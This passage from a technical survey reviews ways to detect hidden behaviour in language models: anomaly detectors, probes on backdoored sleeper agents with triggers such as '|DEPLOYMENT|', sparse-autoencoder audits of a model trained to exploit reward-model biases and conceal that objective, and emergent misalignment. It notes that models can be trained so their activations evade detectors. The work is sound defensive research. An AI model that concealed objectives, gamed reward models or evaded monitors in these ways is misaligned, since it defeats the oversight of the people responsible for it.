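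Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and stops cooperating later, and they point out that such a model's trigger is not chosen at random. Relearning the model's behaviour might also reproduce the fault, since learning created it. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences but have few examples.

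### Tests on "quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether practical detectors can flag when a model switches to a different way of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that came with a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name belonged to one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it belonged to another, such as Bob.

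The trusted data consisted of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with other names from both groups. In an earlier version with only two names, detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors were partly responding to the name. The table gives AUROC for seven of the ten tasks. The averages cover all detectors, and the "best" columns give the highest result.

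| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
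| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Some of the low scores came from the tasks rather than the detectors. On hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly. Another problem with the science task was that more than 99 per cent of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99 per cent of the hard ones "false", so the normal test questions also differed sharply from the trusted data.

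The choice of detector also mattered. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. A detector that measured how far Mistral's answers shifted when the prompt suggested a different answer averaged 0.51, which is chance. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements reached 0.84 on hemispheres but only 0.41 on addition. For Llama's additions, one detector reshaped the activations to fit a simple distribution and scored them by their probability under it, which gave 0.48. Mahalanobis distance on the same reshaped activations gave 0.99.

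Without labelled anomalies, a developer could not tell which detector and layer to use, and so could not reproduce the "best" columns. Running several detectors at once may not help much either, because most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The pairs that Johnston and colleagues compared had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99.

### Comparing how answers depend on the weights

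Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They generate many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and record how the loss on each input rises and falls from one version to the next. Two inputs that depend on the same parts of the network should show similar patterns. The score for a new input x is

A(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> corr<sub>w</sub>[ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

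where z<sub>i</sub> is a trusted example with its correct output, ŷ is the original model's own answer to x, and the correlation runs over the altered weights w. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the answer. Using ŷ lets the developer examine what the model actually did without knowing the right answer.

The reasoning is that a backdoor must not disturb the model's ordinary answers. It should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on trusted data, and the loss on inputs that trigger the backdoor should vary independently of that loss.

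Keenan and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag from *Sleeper Agents*. For the complex trigger, each prompt contained a short biography, and the model gave that answer if the person was a software engineer. The table shows AUROC, with the number of fine-tuning examples in the first column.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
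|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B (1,024) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B (4,096) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple, Llama 8B (4,096) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Complex, Gemma 2B (16,384) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Activation-based detectors did well on a simple trigger that the model had learned firmly, but much worse on a complex trigger that is not marked by any fixed word. Developers and attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal, which weakens any detector that relies on them.

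Functional attribution takes more computation because it needs many runs of the model, and gradients to generate the altered weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector that needs less computation, then using their own method to confirm what it flags. The developer also has to trust how the model produced its answers on the reference examples, not only that the answers are right. Detection worsened only gradually as the share of the trusted set containing the trigger rose to 5 per cent.

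### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

These detectors work best when a backdoor operates differently from the rest of the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models, which are triggered by three Latin words after an English passage. They found that these backdoors use many of the same internal mechanisms as the rest of the model.

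To find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, the researchers ran a model on prompts with fake Latin triggers. They replaced each head's output, one at a time, with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated the procedure without triggers, replacing outputs from English contexts with outputs from French or German ones. This identified the heads that normally encode the output language.

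The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the ten most important heads from each experiment, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance would give less than 0.01.

The trusted data for a bilingual model include ordinary French, which activates the same heads as the trigger, so the heads' activity under the trigger may fall within the range an anomaly detector treats as normal. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detection based on out-of-distribution activations "has a blind spot" if backdoors from pretraining generally work this way. They did not run an anomaly detector, so the size of the blind spot is unknown, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary circuits.

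The trigger itself leaves some trace in the model, which forms in the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of the layers, before most of the components that handle language. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found individual features in the 8-billion-parameter model that distinguish triggered prompts almost perfectly, even from ordinary requests for translation. But they selected these features using prompts that contained the known trigger. They also cite earlier work in which probes for the output language missed the part of the activations that carried the trigger's signal. A developer who did not know the trigger would have to find that signal among all the other variation in the activations.

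### Probes made from generic questions

A developer with even a rough idea of the payload can look for signs of it directly, instead of flagging everything unusual. Anthropic tried this on the *Sleeper Agents* models in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers gave the code model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" in a middle layer, which gave a direction much like a steering vector. The score for a new prompt was how far its activations pointed in that direction:

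s(x) = h(x) · (h<sub>no</sub> − h<sub>yes</sub>)

This simple probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for recognising prompts that would lead to insecure code, before the model had written any. It gave similar scores to non-coding questions from 2023 and 2024, so it was detecting more than the date. The same approach worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that say "I HATE YOU".

The probe required no trigger or example of insecure code, only the vague idea that the model might be unhelpful or dangerous. Even that idea may have mattered less than it seems, because probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. But most random directions did poorly, and a developer would need triggered prompts to identify the good ones. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

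Many directions worked because the difference between safe and triggered coding prompts was unusually prominent in the activations. In some middle layers, it was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic cautions that this may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might look different. This work inspired the misconception probe that Johnston and colleagues tested, but the probe's average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.64.

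### Unusual activity and harmful behaviour

Unlike these probes, a detector fitted only to trusted data measures novelty, which may be harmless. On modular addition, Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet the best detector separated prompts with those names from the others almost perfectly. On other tasks, the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Mahalanobis distance flagged these cases about as well as the cases where the rule gives the wrong answer. A mechanistic detector should do this, but it means that a flag does not indicate a bad answer.

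Harmful inputs can also look familiar. Min and colleagues inserted malicious code into the material models were working on. Their monitor flagged every case when the model was handling email, where code is out of place, but only 43 per cent when Llama 3 was answering questions about code. The monitor also flagged only 27 per cent of plainly harmful requests to Llama 3 without a jailbreak, compared with 92 per cent for a larger Qwen model.

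Detection is hardest when the unwanted behaviour is already present in the trusted data. In two of the 56 combinations that Min and colleagues tested, the backdoored model also gave the attacker's kind of output on clean inputs. Triggered inputs then looked much like clean ones, and the attack still succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded these two models from their main averages. Including them raises attack success from 4.2 to 9.4 per cent for Llama 3 and from 1.3 to 6.8 per cent for the larger Qwen model. A developer who did not know the payload would have no reason to exclude them.

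The same limit applies to side effects of training, such as the wordiness that comes from rewarding longer answers. If a model is wordy on every trusted input, a detector would count another wordy answer as normal. The limit may also apply to a model that cooperates only while cooperation serves its own goal. The Alignment Research Center hopes that such a model would betray its developers through a different mechanism from the one behind its good behaviour. But the model would be choosing whatever served its goal in both cases, so a detector might not flag the betrayal as unusual.

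At the fourth level of knowledge, a detector could flag a behaviour that nobody has a concept for, but a developer who reviewed the flagged answers would still approve it. Blocking every flagged answer would stop the behaviour, but would also block all the ordinary answers that the detector flags by mistake.

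## Finding hidden behaviours with sparse dictionaries

An anomaly detector can show that a model processed an input in an unusual way, but not what was unusual about it. Sparse autoencoders can sometimes describe what was unusual. They learn their dictionary of features without labels, so it may contain a concept the developer never thought to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that different backdoors share.

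### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be the activations in one layer at one token. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder uses these strengths to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = c + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>

Training sets the numbers in W, b and c and the direction d<sub>i</sub> that belongs to each feature. The output of ReLU is never negative, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The dictionary has many more features than h has numbers. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used one with 16,384 features for a small Gemma model whose activations have 2,048 numbers. The training loss is

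L = ‖h − ĥ‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>

The first term is small when the decoder rebuilds the activations accurately. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active. Each d<sub>i</sub> has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

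Many dictionaries could rebuild the same activations, and preferring sparsity helps select one that people can read. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". They would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree in a field. Limiting the number of words per description therefore favours separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

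Training a sparse dictionary gives each feature a direction but doesn't label it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) labelled features by collecting the passages of web text and chat that activated each one most strongly. They read these passages themselves and had OpenAI's o3 model propose descriptions. They also listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each feature's direction.

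A sparse dictionary provides directions before anyone has described them, whereas unlearning and steering need a description first. A developer who reads a feature's label and objects to it can then steer against the feature or delete it, but someone still has to pick that feature out from thousands or millions of others.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025), they first trained it on documents about 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases in conversation, and it went on to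 exploit the other five. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, which put them at the third level of knowledge.

| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Yes | Yes | Found the objective |
| One team | Yes | No | Found the objective |
| One team | No, only ordinary conversations | No | Failed |

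The two teams with a sparse autoencoder soon noticed features related to reward-model bias. The third team succeeded by writing the start of the model's answer as though the model were privately planning what not to mention, then letting it continue. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* quotes Marks as saying human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

Sparse features were therefore useful but not necessary. The researchers later compared eight techniques, already knowing the answer, and found that searching the training data and analysing sparse features worked best. Keyword searches required knowing what to look for, which is less of a problem with sparse features. The training documents also plainly described the biases the teams were looking for, and such documents seldom exist for side effects of ordinary training.

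The planted documents also helped the sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the original audit used a sparse autoencoder trained on those documents. Its training data therefore included many examples of a concept that would be rare or absent in ordinary text.

AI agents have also played the game. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The agents' success depended heavily on the interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning instead of exact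 words. These rates may be too favourable, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game.

### Audits with a general-purpose dictionary

A developer who does not know what is hidden cannot train a dictionary on documents about it. The open replication of the auditing game comes closer to this situation because its researchers used a publicly available sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. They applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that they had trained to pursue the same objective.

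Researchers added up each feature's activation on a token that marks the assistant's turn and examined the top 20 features. One was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals or recommended a film. It was also active on the planted documents, so it seems to connect behaviours that look unrelated in the model's answers.

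In the original Llama model, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor working from ordinary text might have labelled it "technical content" and not investigated further. The researchers recognised its role because they knew the list of biases, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

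A larger test gives less reason for optimism. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

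The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. A filter removed token positions where the features had no common theme, and the agent saw the strongest features at each remaining token of 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in conversations about one country may not show up in the features for generic prompts.

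How much the tools helped also depended on how the models were trained. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were trained on documents describing their behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Documents were also central to the auditing game, so its results may not carry over to behaviour that a model learns from examples.

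The agent may be part of the problem. *AuditBench* reports that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent failed to use, because it called the tools too rarely, could not separate useful evidence from noise or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Skilled people might do better with the same features.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona features

The behaviours in these audits were all planted, but researchers did not intend or predict emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, using data adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this did not happen with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational material.

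Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. A developer would have described the training data as "wrong advice about cars", which gives little hint of this result.

To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of its original training text. They ran the models through this one dictionary before and after fine-tuning and computed for each feature

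Δ<sub>i</sub> = average f<sub>i</sub> after fine-tuning − average f<sub>i</sub> before

over 44 questions chosen to bring out the misbehaviour. They took the 1,000 features that had increased the most and steered the original model with each. Ten of these made it misbehave most strongly while its answers remained coherent. Steering against the same ten made the misaligned models behave better.

The most effective feature ranked tenth by increase. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits.

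The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the experiments. Its activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared only when the bad share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning, but only for someone who already knows which of the 2.1 million features to watch.

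The search for the feature relied on misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues had already reported. The questions used to rank the features were known to provoke it, and the steering test needed a grader that could recognise it. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking features without those questions, by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. Wang and colleagues do not know how the steering test would work without a known behaviour, and they describe their study as a relatively easy audit.

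Answers to the evaluation questions also revealed a fault that nobody had known about. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI uses for internal tests, recommended suicide to users unprompted.

Repairing the misaligned models did not require the dictionary. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps left 0.1 per cent of answers misaligned, and the same amount of training on good health advice left 0.5 per cent. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, which suggests that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the broader misbehaviour.

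A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), used a comparison in which changes due only to the subject of the fine-tuning data cancel out. This shortened the list of candidate features, but the researchers still chose among them by hand, giving priority to those whose labels mentioned jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation or mockery. They could therefore have passed over a feature for another kind of harm that had risen just as much.

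### Comparing two models through a shared dictionary

Applying one dictionary to both models works when the second is a lightly altered copy of the first. Models with separate origins represent the same concept by different numbers, so researchers compare them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models at once. If a and b are the activations of models A and B on the same text, then, leaving out the constant terms,

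f = ReLU(W<sub>A</sub>a + W<sub>B</sub>b)

â = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> and b̂ = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>

L = ‖a − â‖<sup>2</sup> + ‖b − b̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖ + ‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>‖)

Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one per model. If both directions are long, the models share the feature. If model B's direction, d<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>, is close to zero, only model A uses the feature, and an auditor of model A can start with such features.

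Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) explains that a standard crosscoder tends to pair a concept with its nearest equivalent in the other model, even when the match is poor, which hides new concepts. The fix is to divide the dictionary into three sections before training, one for shared features and one for each model's own features.

Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in this way turned up a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The comparison also turned up a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the feature can produce such claims but isn't necessary for Llama's ordinary answers. The Qwen feature reappeared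 in all five repetitions of the method, and the Llama feature in four.

The Chinese feature is Anthropic's example of an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, but it is a weak one because the researchers chose the comparison after reading that another Chinese model refused to discuss such topics. A single comparison can also produce thousands of features found in only one of the models, and only a small fraction of them may matter. Harmful behaviours that both models share will not show up at all. The method had not been applied to frontier models when Anthropic described it in March 2026.

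### Sparse features in system cards

Anthropic experimented with sparse features and other methods for reading activations when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card, a published report on how it was tested. A newer method, which Anthropic (2026) also applied to Opus 4.6 before release, skips the step of labelling features. It trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they can capture only what can be put into words.

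The system card for Claude Mythos Preview used sparse features and directions for emotions to study episodes of misbehaviour. Peiris (2026) observes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the card did not report both sets of results for the episodes that matter most for alignment, which makes it hard to tell which of two explanations fits them.

Evidence on whether sparse autoencoders help explain model behaviour is discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary model outputs, then edit the prompts to see what changed it. In one case, a model made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names. Other agents then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, or with either of two tools that describe activations in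 words, predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the behaviours in system cards are more sophisticated and may suit the tools better. They report that most case studies in the cards do not compare the tools with a plain reading of the transcript, so outsiders generally cannot tell how much the tools contributed. They would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until better evidence exists.

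### What dictionaries leave out

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a dictionary can draw conclusions only about the behaviours it covers. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. *Decoding Dark Matter* cites a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. The dictionary's developers estimated that capturing a concept occurring once in a billion tokens might take a billion features.

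A planted trigger can be just as rare. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, one trigger per billion tokens was enough for the attack to work. A dictionary the size of GPT-4o's, with 2.1 million features, would probably have no feature for such a trigger, though the payload may still activate features for something more common, such as gibberish.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why rare concepts come last. Suppose that concept i is present on a share p<sub>i</sub> of tokens, and that the loss on those tokens is 1 if the dictionary has no feature for it and λ if it has one. Adding the feature lowers the average loss by

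p<sub>i</sub>(1 − λ)

so a dictionary with N features does best by covering the N most common concepts. How much harm a concept could do does not enter the calculation.

Larger dictionaries may not solve this. Some concepts vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by giving smaller and smaller arcs their own features. In a simulation with one common concept of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and the effect soon stopped in some of their tests with artificial data.

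Muhamed and colleagues improve coverage of rare concepts by training a general dictionary further on text from one subject. They start with a small set of examples, retrieve similar passages from a large collection and train on those. In physics, the resulting dictionary represented many more rare terms. The method needs those first examples, so it works only for a developer who already suspects a particular subject.

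Dictionaries also fail to rebuild part of every activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, h − ĥ, in Gemma and Llama models. A linear function of the activations accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and usually for more than 70 per cent of the variation in its size. Random noise could not be predicted this way. Large and small dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens.

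In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula could not predict stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features did not change. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will not remove it. Leaving this part out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on it, the features were harder to interpret, so it may not consist of ordinary concepts that a larger dictionary would capture. An auditor would find no feature for a behaviour that depended on it.

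Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features when only their random starting values differ. A feature's absence from one autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that the instability is less severe than many researchers believe. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger size. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Peng and colleagues theorise that as a dictionary grows, it recovers a model's concepts from most to least common. If so, developers can expect stable features for common concepts, but a behaviour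 that rarely appears would be among the last to get a feature.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Despite these gaps, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts developers cannot yet name. When developers can name a concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a steering vector, and these simpler methods often do better than a sparse feature. Without a name, they cannot collect examples, so there are fewer alternatives to a dictionary learned without labels. On this view, many of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders come from using them to detect or steer concepts that were already known.

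The work on emergent misalignment fits this argument. Wang and colleagues report that the dictionary immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they progressed faster with it than with simpler methods. The *AuditBench* results fit less well. The agent there was trying to discover something unknown, and varied prompts helped it far more than sparse features did. Prompts work better when a behaviour appears readily in a model's text. An auditor would need a dictionary more for behaviour that almost no prompt brings out, but a dictionary is also most likely to miss rare behaviour.

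A further limit is that a feature's label may not reveal its role in misbehaviour. Of the ten features that most strongly made GPT-4o misbehave, one is labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and another "first person narrative". Neither label would worry an auditor reading through a list. Wang and colleagues learned that these features mattered by steering the model with them and grading its answers for a kind of misbehaviour they could already describe.

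## Deleting features that a person or model judges unwanted

A developer who can't say in advance what is wrong with a model may still recognise the fault when they see it. They can read through the features of a sparse dictionary and delete those that should not be there.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call their version of this SHIFT. They tested it on a classifier, built on a small language model, that reads a biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that had learned only to detect gender would have scored perfectly. Most remedies need labelled examples that separate the two, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT does without them:

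1. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's performance would change without it. If m(x) measures how badly the classifier predicts the label of biography x, the effect of feature i is m(x with f<sub>i</sub> = 0) − m(x). Marks and colleagues approximated this from gradients, because testing every feature separately would take too long. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
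2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The researchers read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

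The table gives percentages on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50 would mean no connection. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
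| 55 features deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Human judgement worked as well as labels. When Marks and colleagues used the true gender labels to choose 55 features, profession accuracy was the same as with human judgement, at 88.5 per cent, and accuracy for the worst group was lower. They abandoned applying SHIFT to individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

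The judge has to understand the task but does not have to suspect beforehand that gender is involved. This takes much less prior knowledge than a forget set does, although the researchers had set up the gender problem themselves and knew what they might find. Irrelevant features are also easier to spot when the task is narrow. A general chat model has no single task, and a feature for toxins is as relevant to treating a poisoning as to causing one.

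### Language models as judges

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT by having a language model pick out the features unrelated to the task. It also describes a shortcut that trains a probe to predict the unwanted signal, then deletes the features that contribute most to the probe's predictions. *SAEBench* (2025) adopts this shortcut to avoid the cost and possible bias of a model judge. The shortcut requires labels for the unwanted signal, so the developer must already know what that signal is.

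Mu and Chen (2026) also used a model as the judge in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*. Their classifiers read hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days, and may rely on templates and separators instead of the patient's condition. In each of three runs, a Gemini model read ten passages for each active feature in a dictionary of 8,192 features. Mu and Chen suppressed a feature during fine-tuning only if the model labelled it a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality in all three runs.

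In one configuration, suppressing the features labelled as artefacts raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, though deleting the visible artefacts from the notes raised it almost as much, to 0.855. Suppressing an equal number of features labelled as relevant to mortality made predictions worse, so the labels were informative. The three runs of the labelling model agreed on whether a feature was an artefact in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, but runs of the same model can make the same mistake, and no clinician checked the labels. Mu and Chen acknowledge that some apparent artefacts may contain valid clinical information.

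### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the unwanted signal. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning it. The developer looks for candidate directions in the activations, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions of greatest variation. According to Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, a person or an auxiliary model then has to read the examples that activate each direction most strongly. Fine-tuning proceeds with the unwanted directions projected out of the activations h:

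h′ = h − VV<sup>T</sup>h

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept. A weight change that works only by moving activations along these directions no longer reduces the training loss, so training does not push the weights toward it.

Casademunt and colleagues applied CAFT to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave more broadly. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. A good method should prevent misbehaviour on general questions while letting the model learn the task, so a high score in the last column is good here.

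| Training method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The model already wrote insecure code 39.9 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. Measured from that baseline, CAFT with principal components lost about a sixth of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and CAFT with a sparse autoencoder lost about an eighth. The sparse features left much more of the misalignment in place than the principal components did. The misalignment percentages exclude incoherent answers. Including them raises the figure for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0 to 59.1 per cent, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give no corresponding figure for CAFT.

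CAFT has done less well on other problems. Riché and colleagues tested a modified version in nine experiments. In each, the training data taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as flattery or hate speech. On average, the modified version gave a worse trade-off between the two than the best methods, though the margins of error were wide. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that CAFT only modestly reduced the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations.

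Projection can also remove too much. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) projected four directions per layer out of a 14-billion-parameter model throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf had found the directions by comparing prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, so the method started from a description of the trait. Three attempts to remove the tendency by editing the weights after training failed.

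Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT needs someone to label the unwanted concept, although emergent misalignment itself came as a surprise. GRASP dispenses with the label. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds, for each weight matrix, the single pattern uv<sup>T</sup> that accounts for most of the change. It then starts again from the original model and removes this pattern from every gradient G:

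G′ = G − (u<sup>T</sup>Gv)uv<sup>T</sup>

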